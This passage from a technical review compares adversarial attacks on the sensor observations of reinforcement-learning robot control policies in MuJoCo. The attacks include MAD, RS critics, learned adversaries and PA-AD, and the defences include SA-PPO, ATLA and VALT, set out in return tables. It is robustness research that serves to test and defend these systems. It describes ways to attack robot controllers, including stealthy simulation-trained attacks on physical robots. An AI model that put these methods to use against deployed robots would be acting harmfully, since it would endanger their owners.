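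According to the notes on GitHub, the undefended PPO policy for Ant should have a return below 500 under RS with a single critic and default settings, and below 300 with the best critic from the search. MAD leaves it with about 1,500, so RS would have beaten MAD on this policy without any search. The choice of critic may matter more on a defended policy. A study gives a new defence an unfair advantage if it tests that defence with one default critic and compares the result with published returns under the best of 30.

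## Return losses measured on PPO, DDPG and TRPO policies

The strongest gradient attacks remove between three quarters and nearly all of an ordinary PPO walking policy's return. DDPG policies lose more than half of their return on every walking task tested. There is too little direct evidence on TRPO to give a figure.

### Ordinary PPO policies

The Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid rows in the table below come from the 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues. The Ant and HalfCheetah rows come from the 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, which did not include the combined attack. Each figure is a mean over 50 episodes of one policy at the standard budget. The V-guided attack lowers the value estimated by PPO's own critic.

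| Task | No attack | Random noise | V-guided | MAD | RS | RS+MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | – |

The lowest return in each row is below the unattacked return by 77 percent for Hopper, 80 percent for Walker2d, 83 percent for Humanoid, 93 percent for HalfCheetah and 95 percent for Ant. HalfCheetah can't fail by falling, so its loss means the robot almost stopped running.

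On Walker2d, MAD reduced the return no more than random noise did, although it changes the torques much more. The gait apparently tolerated those changes, but not the perturbations chosen using the RS critic. The 2021 study tested another, more fragile Walker2d policy, whose return was 3,007 under noise, 2,869 under MAD and 1,336 under RS. The difference between noise and MAD is well within chance. Testing with only noise and MAD would have missed most of the weakness in both policies.

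MAD was far more effective on Humanoid, where its result is within about one standard error of the RS result. This is probably because Humanoid's state vector has many more entries. At the standard budgets, the error vector can reach a length of 1.45 in normalised units on Humanoid but only 0.21 on Walker2d. An error that large can change the torques so much that the direction of the change hardly matters. Random noise with the same budget did no harm on Humanoid, because hundreds of random errors mostly cancel out in the policy's output.

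The 2021 study also included a "snooping" attack, which doesn't need the victim's weights. The attacker records 100 episodes of states and actions, trains a network of the same shape to imitate the victim, runs MAD on the imitation and gives the resulting false readings to the victim. On HalfCheetah this left a return of 1,637, compared with 1,836 when MAD was run on the victim itself. The difference is only 1.2 standard errors, so the two attacks were about equally strong. The snooping attack was weaker on Ant, where it left 3,668 compared with 1,759 for direct MAD, and on Hopper, where the figures were 2,234 and 1,410. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have given those two policies some protection.

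### Ordinary DDPG policies

DDPG has its own action-value critic, so the attacker can use the corrected Q-guided attack instead of the V-guided one. These results are from Zhang and colleagues (2020).

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Q-guided | MAD | RS | RS+MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,302 | 3,086 | 2,504 | 2,745 | 606 | 2,056 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 | 1,828 | 1,301 | 1,564 | 959 | 790 |
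| Ant | 1,487 | 1,473 | 187 | 180 | 336 | 142 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −8.7 | −24.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 | −27.9 |

Two of the attacked policies walked poorly even before the attack. The PPO policies for Ant and Walker2d had returns of 5,687 and 4,620, while the DDPG Walker2d policy's return varied between episodes by almost as much as its mean. This variation makes its 58 percent loss hard to compare with an 80 percent loss on a PPO policy that walked steadily.

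Only RS made the pendulum fall, perhaps because it pushed the cart the same way at every step rather than because of a more accurate critic. The undefended policy never drops the pole, so it earns 1 at every step and every recorded action leads to the same return. A critic trained on those records can't learn which torques are dangerous, but smoothing may have left it with a slope of the same sign in every state, which would produce the constant pushes. The small spread in the results, 92 ± 1, fits this explanation. MAD picks a new direction at each step, so many of its pushes would cancel out.

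On Ant, the Q-guided attack reduced the return to 187 and RS reduced it to 336, a gap of about three standard errors. MAD, which uses no critic, did as well as the Q-guided attack. As on Humanoid, the permitted perturbation was large. DDPG's budget for Ant allows a perturbation of length 2.11 in normalised units, more than for any other walking task. Both critics learned from the data of a policy that barely walked, which may be why the extra training for RS brought no advantage.

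The ranking of the attacks therefore varies by victim policy. RS was the best single attack on three of the five DDPG policies, if the result from Walker2d's small sample is reliable, but it was the worst gradient attack on Ant and Reacher.

### Spread across episodes, training runs and budgets

Fifty episodes are usually enough to tell a strong attack from a weak one on a single policy. PPO Hopper's return under RS had a standard deviation of only 33, so the robot fell at nearly the same point every time. Close results are less certain. DDPG Walker2d scored 790 ± 985 under RS+MAD and 959 ± 1,001 under RS, which is no evidence that the combined attack was stronger.

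Differences between training runs are harder to judge from the tables. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues plotted the lowest returns of at least 15 PPO and 15 SA-PPO agents per task. The median and both quartiles were higher for SA-PPO, so its advantage did not depend on one unusually strong agent.

The Hopper and Walker2d results in the two papers are hard to reconcile. The 2021 unattacked returns for PPO Hopper (3,167), SA-PPO Hopper (3,705) and SA-PPO Walker2d (4,487) match the 2020 figures to within about one point, but the attacked returns differ by far more than chance allows. Noise left SA-PPO Hopper with 3,709 in 2020 and 2,710 in 2021, while RS left SA-PPO Walker2d with 2,168 in 2020 and 3,808 in 2021. Perhaps the team attacked newly trained agents but reused the old unattacked returns. If so, the percentage losses for these rows of the 2021 study are unreliable. The Ant and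 HalfCheetah rows have no 2020 counterpart.

The 2020 paper also plots return against ε. SA-PPO's lowest return was above PPO's at every ε, which is more convincing than a ranking at a single value. RS and RS+MAD were usually the strongest attacks, and MAD was competitive only on ordinary PPO.

### The evidence on TRPO

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, ran the most direct test of TRPO on a MuJoCo body, using Swimmer, a jointed chain that moves through a fluid and cannot fall. The attack took ten projected gradient steps from a random starting point to change the action distribution as much as possible. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, this attack differs from MAD only in how it moves away from the true state.

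Shen and colleagues ran ten episodes for each policy and error size ε, and reported the returns only as curves. Ordinary TRPO's return fell as ε grew, under both random noise and the attack. The return fell more slowly for a version of TRPO trained with a penalty on action changes, much like the one in SA-PPO.

This shows that gradient attacks can hurt a TRPO policy, but we can infer little from a swimmer about how easily a TRPO walker would fall. The other TRPO results don't fill this gap, because Mandlekar and colleagues did not include their observation attacks on walkers in their paper, and Duan and colleagues attacked TRPO policies that steered cars.

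PPO's results are the best available guide to how much return TRPO policies lose under attack. Both algorithms train the same kinds of policy and critic, so the MAD and RS attacks work on TRPO without modification. But the size of the loss could differ, since even two PPO policies for Walker2d gave quite different results under noise and MAD.

### Soft actor-critic and newer PPO victims

Recent studies have largely replaced DDPG with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also learns a Q function but rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) tested SAC at the usual values of ε. They trained several agents per setting, chose the median one and ran it for 20 episodes per attack.

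| SAC victim, 2025 | No attack | Random noise | Q-guided | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,199 | 3,213 | 3,281 | 3,194 | 3,337 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 | 5,601 | 3,550 | 4,288 | 2,732 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 | 6,411 | 3,424 | 3,288 | 4,215 |
| Ant | 6,583 | 996 | −23 | −27 | −106 |

RS cut the return of the PPO and DDPG Hoppers by 75 percent or more but slightly raised the return of the SAC Hopper. To explain this, Nakanishi and colleagues cite earlier theory that rewarding varied actions, as SAC does, makes a policy tolerate disturbances. That can't fully explain the result, because SAC's Ant policy collapsed under plain random noise. Ant's contact-force inputs may be responsible, because noise gives them values that were rare in training.

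The same ε can allow different physical errors for different victim policies, so comparisons between algorithms are less reliable than comparisons between attacks on one policy.

The new PPO results differ sharply from the old ones. On HalfCheetah, RS cut the return from 5,917 to 4,448, a loss of 25 percent, compared with 93 percent in 2021. Part of the gap is probably due to memory, because Nakanishi and colleagues used recurrent PPO policies, which carry information from earlier observations, wherever the published code offered them. The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues also tested a recurrent PPO policy on HalfCheetah, and RS cut its return from 5,609 to 2,899, a loss of 48 percent. The quality of the RS critics may explain some of the rest.

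V-guided attacks had erratic effects, as expected from the algebra. On the 2025 PPO Hopper policy, the attack raised the mean return from 3,018 to 3,569 and nearly eliminated the variation between episodes. On HalfCheetah, it reduced the mean return to 3,447, making it the most damaging gradient attack on that policy.

### Training on attacked observations

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried to defend PPO policies by attacking them during training, so that they would learn from the false readings. They used the V-guided attack at either half or all of the training steps. The resulting policies could hardly move, even when tested without an attack. Those attacked at half the steps returned 174 on Hopper, −11 on Walker2d and 234 on Humanoid, and those attacked at every step returned 6 on Hopper.

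Percentage losses are misleading for policies whose returns are already very low. The strongest attack cut the return of the Humanoid policy trained under constant attack from 141 to 113, a loss of only 20 percent.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues again trained PPO against critic-based attacks, and this time the policies learned to walk. Without an attack, their returns were 2,755 on Hopper, 4,058 on Walker2d, 3,469 on Ant and 5,241 on HalfCheetah. Under the RS attack, their returns were between 1,219 and 1,713, higher than ordinary PPO's on all four tasks. The collapse in 2020 may therefore have been due to the training settings as much as to the method.

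DDPG tolerated this kind of training better but gained little from it. The Hopper policy trained with attacks at half the steps had a return of 2,694 when not attacked. (The 2020 paper's main table gives 3,302, which is the undefended policy's return; the appendix has the correct figure.) RS reduced its return to 41, compared with 606 for the undefended policy. The pendulum also fell sooner, after 39 steps instead of 92.

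### Training for smooth actions

SA-PPO and its DDPG counterpart, SA-DDPG, instead penalise changes in the action. One version of each estimates the largest possible change with SGLD, and the other bounds it with a convex relaxation. Robust-SAC applies the same penalty to SAC.

WocaR-PPO, a defence from 2022, estimates the worst value the policy could receive within the box and trains the policy to raise it. VALT, Nakanishi and colleagues' method, builds a simulated adversary into SAC's value estimates, so it needs no extra episodes. The table compares MAD with the strongest gradient attack on each policy. The SA rows are from 2020 and the others are from 2025.

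| Defended policy | Task | No attack | MAD | Lowest return under a gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO (SGLD) | Humanoid | 6,624 | 6,586 | 6,074 (RS+MAD) |
| SA-PPO (convex) | Humanoid | 6,401 | 6,380 | 4,690 (RS+MAD) |
| SA-PPO (convex) | Hopper | 3,704 | 3,443 | 1,224 (RS+MAD) |
| SA-DDPG (convex) | Ant | 2,254 | 2,106 | 1,820 (RS) |
| SA-DDPG (SGLD) | Walker2d | 3,318 | 3,252 | 1,210 (Q-guided) |
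| Robust-SAC | HalfCheetah | 6,350 | 5,837 | 2,601 (Q-guided) |
| Robust-SAC | Ant | 6,790 | 4,847 | 937 (RS) |
| WocaR-PPO | Hopper | 3,689 | 2,701 | 1,575 (RS) |
| VALT-SOFT | Ant | 6,719 | 5,287 | 2,757 (Q-guided) |

SA-PPO's result on Humanoid is the most impressive. The SGLD version lost only 8 percent of its return under attack, while ordinary PPO lost 83 percent. The SGLD version also walked better without an attack, though part of that advantage may come from PPO's sensitivity to its settings on this task. Zhang and colleagues had to lower PPO's learning rates to raise its return from about 2,000 to about 5,000, whereas SA-PPO did well with either set of learning rates.

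Nearly all these policies are much less robust than their results under MAD suggest. Robust-SAC on HalfCheetah lost 8 percent of its return under MAD and 59 percent under the Q-guided attack. The small action changes that remain possible after such training can still reduce return if the attacker uses a critic to choose them well.

*Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relies on this weaker kind of test. It attacked Hopper with MAD at ε = 0.15, twice the usual budget. Ordinary PPO's return fell from 2,741 to 970, WocaR's from 3,136 to 1,510, and that of RADIAL, another defence that trains for consistent actions, from 3,737 to 2,401. The paper's own two defences kept returns of 2,783 and 2,910. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL's return fell from 4,724 to 4,008. These are clear improvements over PPO, but the comparison doesn't include RS, the attack that did the most damage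 to WocaR's Hopper policy in 2025.

The same paper reports that a PGD attack with ε = 5/255, or about 0.02, reduced ordinary PPO's return to 36 on Hopper and −27 on HalfCheetah. The attack did far more damage than MAD with a far smaller budget, which is surprising. Budgets in 255ths are normally used for pixels, so the two values of ε may not be on the same scale.

### Real resistance or a failed search

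A defended policy can score well under attack because its behaviour is stable or because its gradients mislead the attacker. A certificate helps distinguish these cases. For a given true state, a convex relaxation bounds how far any false state in the box can move the action. This bound does not depend on an attacker's search, so misleading gradients cannot make it look better.

Zhang and colleagues computed upper limits on how much an attack could change any one torque in DDPG policies, whose torques run from −1 to 1. For SA-DDPG on Hopper, the limit averaged 0.041, so its torques are stable near the states it visits. For ordinary DDPG it averaged 1.79, which rules out almost nothing because the full range is only 2. The true gap may be even larger, because the team used a looser method for the defended policies.

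RS+MAD still cut that policy's return from 3,128 to 1,202. Small torque errors can evidently tip Hopper over if they keep pushing it the wrong way. The limits are also averages, and may be looser in the unusual states an attacked robot reaches.

InvertedPendulum shows the reverse. The limit for SA-DDPG was 0.787, barely better than the 0.992 for ordinary DDPG, but SA-DDPG kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps under every attack. The ordinary policy also survived every attack except RS, so this is weak evidence of robustness and may only mean that the attacks were ineffective.

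For PPO, the certificates limit the KL divergence between the action distributions. SA-PPO reduced the limit from 32 to 0.12 on Hopper and from 925,140 to 3.5 on Humanoid. Even 0.12 allows a total variation distance of about 0.2, and the theorem on lost return gives no useful bound above roughly a twentieth of that distance. The certificates therefore limit how much an attacker can change the actions, but they don't guarantee any particular return.

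Imitation attacks, which compute false readings on a copy of the victim, provide another check. If these readings do more harm than those computed on the victim itself, the victim's own gradients are probably a poor guide. In the 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues, SA-PPO's return on Ant was 4,662 under direct MAD and 4,079 under the imitation attack, a gap of more than four standard errors. Direct MAD was much stronger than the imitation attack against the ordinary Ant policy. Some of SA-PPO's apparent resistance to MAD on Ant therefore came from the search failing to find more harmful readings.

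The damage also depends on which critic the attack uses. Against VALT-EPS, a version of VALT that mixes random and gradient-based errors in training, RS reduced the HalfCheetah return from 6,027 to 5,834, while the Q-guided attack reduced it to 4,647. The RS critic learns from unattacked episodes, whereas VALT's own critic estimates the return if attacks continue. Nakanishi and colleagues found that lowering the estimate of a critic like VALT's often did almost as much damage as an optimal adversary would. A defence can therefore give the attacker a better critic than the attacker could train with RS.

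The SAC policy on Hopper kept a return of at least 2,979 even under learned adversaries, compared with 3,199 without an attack, so its resistance appears to be real, at least at this budget. On Walker2d, Robust-PPO, the paper's version of SA-PPO, kept 4,097 of its 4,323 return under the strongest gradient attack, but only 281 under a learned adversary.

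## Attacks that plan over many steps, 2020 to 2026

MAD, RS and the Q-guided attack choose each false reading separately. Even a perfect critic would not remove this weakness, because Q gives the return the policy would get if the attack stopped after the current step.

A simplified example shows how much this can matter. A running robot earns a reward of 3 per step. It can lean forward by up to two notches, but at three it falls and the episode ends. Without an attack, the policy brings it upright again within one step. At every step, the attacker can give the policy one of two false readings. One shortens the robot's stride, which reduces that step's reward by 0.5 but leaves the robot upright. The other tips the robot forward by one notch without reducing that step's reward.

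When the robot is upright, the loss under an exact Q-function is 0.5 for shortening the stride and 0 for tipping the robot, since the policy would correct the lean at the next step. The Q-guided attacker therefore shortens the stride every time, which reduces the return over 1,000 steps from 3,000 to 2,500. An attacker who tips the robot three times in a row ends the episode with a return of at most 9. Once the robot is leaning by two notches, the critic's values do show that a third would end the episode, but the Q-guided attacker never tips it that far.

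### Planning through a model of the robot

One remedy is to predict where a series of false readings will lead. Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, proposed a two-step attack of this kind. The attacker first learns a dynamics model f, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then uses it to choose the perturbations. In general form, the attacker looks for errors δ₀, δ₁, …, δ_H₋₁ inside the permitted box that minimise

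c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(s_H), where sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, π(sₖ + δₖ))

The cost c is low in states the attacker wants, such as a fallen robot, and H is the number of steps planned. The prediction includes the victim's policy, so the plan accounts for both the victim's corrections and the later false readings. On the simplified runner, the attacker finds the fall by planning three steps ahead, but not two.

The attacker can still use gradients. An error at step k changes the next state by (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s), and a change in that state affects the following one by

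∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s)

The first term resembles the one Zhang and colleagues removed from the critic-guided attack, but it belongs here because the robot has actually moved by then.

Weng and colleagues tested the attack on the MuJoCo tasks Cartpole, Fish, Walker and Humanoid. They found it much more effective than attacks that don't use a dynamics model at lowering performance and at driving the robot into unsafe states.

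The dynamics model may not have to be very accurate. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) used the same approach on a version of Ant whose joints are shared among four cooperating agents. Its dynamics model learned from random actions, so that it would not fit only the trained policy's movements. A model trained for one pass over 200,000 samples produced about as strong an attack as one trained for 100 passes over a million. A sign-based update may explain part of this, since the model only has to get the direction of each error right. Inaccuracy should matter more in long plans, because each predicted state contains the errors of the ones before it.

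Fan and colleagues also use a dynamics model in one of their 2026 attacks, but it predicts only one step ahead. The model takes the true observation and the action that an imitation of the victim would choose on the false one, and a learned cost scores the predicted result. The search starts again at every control step. The attack therefore does not plan a sequence, and on the simplified runner it could miss the fall just as Q does.

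### The adversary as a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning removes the need for both the model and the fixed planning length. For a fixed victim, the strongest adversary in the SA-MDP is the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the adversary chooses ŝ and the next state follows

p̂(s′|s,ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a)

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues turned this result into an attack. Their adversary is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. It receives the true state and outputs an error for each entry, and the code clips the result to the box. The victim acts on the false state, and PPO trains the adversary using the negative of the victim's reward. The attacker doesn't need the victim's gradients, but the victim has to run for many episodes while the adversary learns.

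The same paper shows that the weakness does not depend on neural networks. In a small grid world with a target and several traps, the victim followed an optimal policy stored as a table. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one square made the victim hit a trap repeatedly. The paper gives the victim's return as minus infinity. This must be the undiscounted sum, because a penalty of 1 per step adds up to at most 10 when γ = 0.9.

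The table compares RS with this learned adversary on ordinary PPO and on SA-PPO, which trains for smooth actions. The last column comes from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, in which Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) developed a second learned attack called PA-AD. They apparently attacked the same policies, since their other figures match those of Zhang and colleagues exactly.

| Victim | No attack | RS | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
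|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| PPO, Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO, Hopper | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| SA-PPO, Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| SA-PPO, HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| SA-PPO, Ant | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

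The learned adversary's clearest gains over RS are on ordinary HalfCheetah and Ant. RS more or less stopped both robots, while the learned adversary made them move backwards. HalfCheetah's backward speed averaged at most 0.66 metres per second, compared with roughly 7 forwards without an attack. This upper limit comes from its average reward of −0.66 per step, part of which is the penalty for effort.

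RS has little chance of finding this behaviour, because its critic learns from recordings of a robot running forwards and no single false reading turns the robot around. The learned adversary tries sequences of false readings and gets a higher reward when one slows the robot or pushes it back. On Hopper and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, RS already does most of the possible damage, so the gap between the two attacks is smaller. For SA-PPO on Hopper, the difference is 54, about half a standard error.

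### Hundreds of adversaries for one victim

Each figure for the learned adversary is the lowest return from a large search. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries per victim, with different learning rates and exploration bonuses, and with and without learning-rate decay. If each adversary trained for 2 million steps, as the Hopper victim did, 150 of them would need 300 million steps, or about 28 days of simulated time in Hopper. By comparison, testing all 30 RS critics takes at most 1.5 million steps, plus the episodes used to train them.

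Luck could explain some of the larger search's advantage. The lowest of 150 equally strong attacks would score about 2.6 standard errors below the true mean, compared with 2.0 for the lowest of 30. The gaps on ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah are ten standard errors or more, so luck explains almost none of them. The gap of 250 on ordinary Walker2d is less certain because it is only about two standard errors.

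The learned adversary did not always find the strongest attack. In the 2021 study, RS reduced the return further than the learned adversary did for five of the 28 victims, four of them recurrent policies. For the recurrent PPO policy on Walker2d, the return was 1,259 under RS and 1,523 under the learned adversary. That gap could be due to chance, but RS was also the stronger attack on both recurrent Walker2d policies that had trained against an adversary. A perfectly trained adversary with access to the victim's memory would do at least as well as RS, because it could choose the same false states.

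A victim with memory is harder to attack because its next action depends on stored information that the adversary does not observe, as well as on the false state. Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary a recurrent network too, so that it could keep track of what the victim had received.

Memory made the PPO policy on HalfCheetah harder to attack with RS but no safer, so the RS result was badly misleading. The recurrent policy kept about half its return under RS, but under the learned adversary its return was −886, lower than the ordinary policy's −660.

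### PA-AD: learning which way to push the action

A direct adversary for Ant has to choose 111 numbers at every step and learn by trial and error which of them matter. But a false reading affects a policy without memory only by changing its action, which for Ant is just eight torques. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the attack into two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the victim's action should change. An "actor", which needs no training, finds the false state that produces that change.

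For continuous actions such as torques, the director outputs a target action â, and the actor solves

minimise ‖π(ŝ) − â‖ over ŝ in B(s)

with gradient steps through the victim's network. The victim executes the resulting action, and the director receives the negative of its reward.

In the two-input example used for the earlier attacks, the policy is a = −2s₁ − s₂, the torque in the true state is −0.3, and the budget allows torques from −0.525 to −0.075. If the director's target is 1, the actor lowers both inputs by 0.075 and the torque becomes −0.075. If the target is −1, the actor raises both by 0.075 and the torque becomes −0.525. MAD gives these two results the same score, so its random first step determines which one it reaches, whereas the director learns from experience which one lowers the robot's long-term reward more.

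Sun and colleagues proved that searching over actions in this way can produce an attack as strong as the strongest adversary in the SA-MDP, provided the director is optimal and the actor always finds the best false state. They also proved that a strongest attack exists among those that push the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director can leave the size of the push to the actor. In practice, the actor's gradient search can get stuck, and the director may not have learned the best targets.

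PA-AD did more damage than the direct adversary on three of the four ordinary PPO policies. Ant, which has by far the longest state vector of the four, shows the largest gap: −2,580 compared with −872. Hopper's return of 160 means that it probably fell within about a second. HalfCheetah is the exception, with −356 under PA-AD and −660 under the direct adversary, a difference of more than five standard errors. Sun and colleagues also found that PA-AD learned faster and depended less on its settings. (On image inputs, where a direct adversary has to choose thousands of pixel values, the difference in learning speed is greater still.)

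Those advantages require the victim's weights. An attacker who can run the victim but not read its weights can still train a direct adversary.

PA-AD was especially damaging to SA-PPO. On Walker2d, RS had removed 15 percent of the defended policy's return, while PA-AD removed 77 percent. On Ant, PA-AD made the defended policy's return negative.

### Training against a learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues also trained the victim against their adversary, in a method called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The victim trains for one round while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary trains for one round against the updated victim, and the cycle repeats.

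A fixed adversary makes the task partially observable for the victim, because the observation no longer identifies the true state. Earlier observations can help the victim infer that state. In the grid world, a policy with eight memory states avoided almost all the damage that had ruined the memoryless policy. The team therefore also trained recurrent victims, some with a penalty on action changes like the one in SA-PPO.

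Under the strongest attack in the 2021 tests, ordinary PPO had a return of −872 on Ant. Alternating training raised this to 33, adding memory raised it to 716, and adding the smoothness penalty raised it to 3,765. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Memory without alternating training gave a return of −513. On HalfCheetah, the returns for ordinary PPO and the three successive additions were −660, 2,170, 2,485 and 4,806, so alternating training contributed much more there than on Ant.

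The finished policies also performed well without an attack. The full combination had a return of 5,359 on Ant, compared with 5,687 for ordinary PPO, and 3,291 on Hopper, compared with 3,167. Part of the improvement in robustness may come from longer training, since the ATLA victims trained for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, while ordinary PPO trained for 2 million. Robustness did not increase steadily during training. On Hopper, the policy saved after 80 percent of training had a return of 3,181 under the RS attack, but the final policy had only 2,244.

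Sun and colleagues then repeated the alternating training with PA-AD as the adversary, and called the result PA-ATLA. The ATLA rows below are for the full version, which includes memory and the smoothness penalty.

| Victim | No attack | RS | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA, Hopper | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| ATLA, Walker2d | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| ATLA, HalfCheetah | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
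| ATLA, Ant | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA, Hopper | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| PA-ATLA, Walker2d | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| PA-ATLA, HalfCheetah | 6,289 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| PA-ATLA, Ant | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

A victim tends to resist the kind of adversary it trained against better than other kinds. On Ant, the ATLA policy kept 70 percent of its return under the direct adversary but only 4 percent under PA-AD. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA policy had a return of 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the direct adversary. PA-AD is optimal in theory, so the direct adversary's stronger attack on Hopper shows how far a trained director and actor can be from the optimum.

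PA-ATLA still has the higher worst-case return on all four tasks. Sun and colleagues ranked the policies by their average return across five tests, one of which was random noise. An average is a poor measure of security because an attacker would choose the most damaging method. The ATLA policy on Ant averages 3,745, even though its return is only 220 under one attack.

### Selecting states and using the past

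*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces STAR, an attack that trains a network to choose which state entries to change most. The sign of the victim's gradient sets the direction of each error, as in the fast gradient sign method, and a learned mask sets its size. Entries marked as critical get an error of βε and the rest get (1 − β)ε, so with β = 0.75 the errors are three quarters and one quarter of the budget ε. The training objective for the mask is the negative of the victim's reward over the episode, plus terms meant to spread the robot's visits over more states.

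Every entry moves by less than ε, so under a box limit the mask only reduces the errors. Smaller errors can't strengthen an attack that already moves every entry in the best direction. But gradient signs often give a bad direction, and the mask can make the attack stronger by shrinking an error that happens to steady the robot.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested STAR on PPO policies for two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, in RaiSim rather than MuJoCo. The state vector has 34 entries. STAR cut the reward per step by 33.9 percent on Aliengo with ε = 0.025, and by 45.4 percent on ANYmal with ε = 0.1. The strongest competing attack, a gradient method designed for images, cut it by 28.4 and 38.2 percent. Over 20 episodes, STAR's lead is about two standard errors on Aliengo and about four on ANYmal.

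Reward per step doesn't count the reward a robot loses by falling early. Going by the reported ratio of falls to control steps, ANYmal fell about once in 4,000 steps without an attack and once in 134 under STAR. Aliengo fell often even without an attack, once in 216 steps, and once in 70 under STAR. The tests compared STAR only with random noise and with gradient attacks that choose each false reading separately, most of which used 10 or 20 gradient steps. They therefore don't show how STAR would compare with RS, the direct adversary or PA-AD.

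The paper's theory does not support the method either. It derives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a successful attack from the change in each action's probability, summed over all actions. Probabilities sum to 1 both before and after the attack, so the changes always sum to zero. As printed, the necessary condition holds for every attack, and the sufficient condition holds only for attacks that leave the policy unchanged.

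The second method uses the past. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to produce each perturbation from the preceding states, actions and perturbations. It learns from 40,000 recorded episodes in which simpler attacks or random noise disturbed the victim. To favour the perturbations that worked, He and colleagues estimate each one's advantage A, which measures how much better for the attacker it was than the usual choice in that state. They then shrink extreme estimates with

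Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|)

so that no estimate can exceed 1/λ in size.

Once trained, the attack computes each perturbation in one pass through the network. He et al. measured 2.1 milliseconds per perturbation on Hopper, compared with 9.6 milliseconds for their multi-step gradient attack. Gymnasium's Hopper chooses a new action every 8 milliseconds, so the multi-step attack may be too slow to keep up with the robot.

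In the robot-control experiments, however, the Hopper, Walker and Humanoid victims received four stacked camera images of 84 by 84 pixels instead of state vectors. If a policy has no memory and receives the full state vector, an adversary can do the most damage possible using only the current true state, so knowing past perturbations cannot raise that maximum. That knowledge could still make a strong attack easier to learn. Similarly, Liang and colleagues found that limiting how quickly the perturbation could change often made their learned adversaries more effective.

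*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) attacked the published PPO policies for Walker2d and Humanoid, in some tests with a universal perturbation, which adds the same error to every observation. On Walker2d, once ε reached 0.12, this fixed error lowered the return more than the fast gradient sign method, which computes a new error at every step. On Humanoid, the fast gradient sign method was stronger. The Walker2d result is evidence that a constant error can harm a gait more than errors chosen separately at each step, although 0.12 is more than twice the usual Walker2d budget.

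### What a cheap gradient test can establish

The best argument for gradient attacks is that they take little computation. An RS critic trains in a few minutes and MAD needs no training, whereas a thorough search for a learned adversary means training a hundred or more reinforcement learning agents. If a policy collapses under RS, the tester already knows that it is fragile. All four ordinary PPO policies lost at least 70 percent of their return under RS, so the learned attacks changed the size of the loss but not the conclusion that these policies are fragile.

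The learned attacks often changed the conclusion about whether a defended policy was robust. Across the 12 defended policies in the two tables, the median policy kept 81 percent of its return under RS and 40 percent under the more damaging of the two learned attacks. RS also overstates robustness by amounts that vary too much between policies for a tester to correct. On HalfCheetah, the share of return that SA-PPO kept fell from 90 percent under RS to 69 percent under the more damaging learned attack, while on Ant it fell from 79 percent to below zero.

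Comparisons between defences can also change with the attack. On Walker2d, SA-PPO outscored ATLA under RS, 3,808 to 3,239. Under PA-AD, SA-PPO scored 1,042 and ATLA scored 1,224, a difference that could be due to chance.

Testers can sensibly start with RS and MAD, then train adversaries only against the policies that withstand them. The RS result is still worth keeping, since it was the lower one on five of the 28 victims in 2021. Both kinds of learned adversary are needed, because each found damage that the other missed.

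Gradient attacks may also be more realistic against a physical robot. Training an adversary directly on the robot would take thousands of episodes, and the owner would probably notice because many would end in a fall. An RS attacker can learn from recordings of normal walking instead. But an intruder with a good simulator and a copy of the policy could train the adversary in simulation, and the owner would see no falls before the attack.

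## Return losses compared with attacks on pixel inputs

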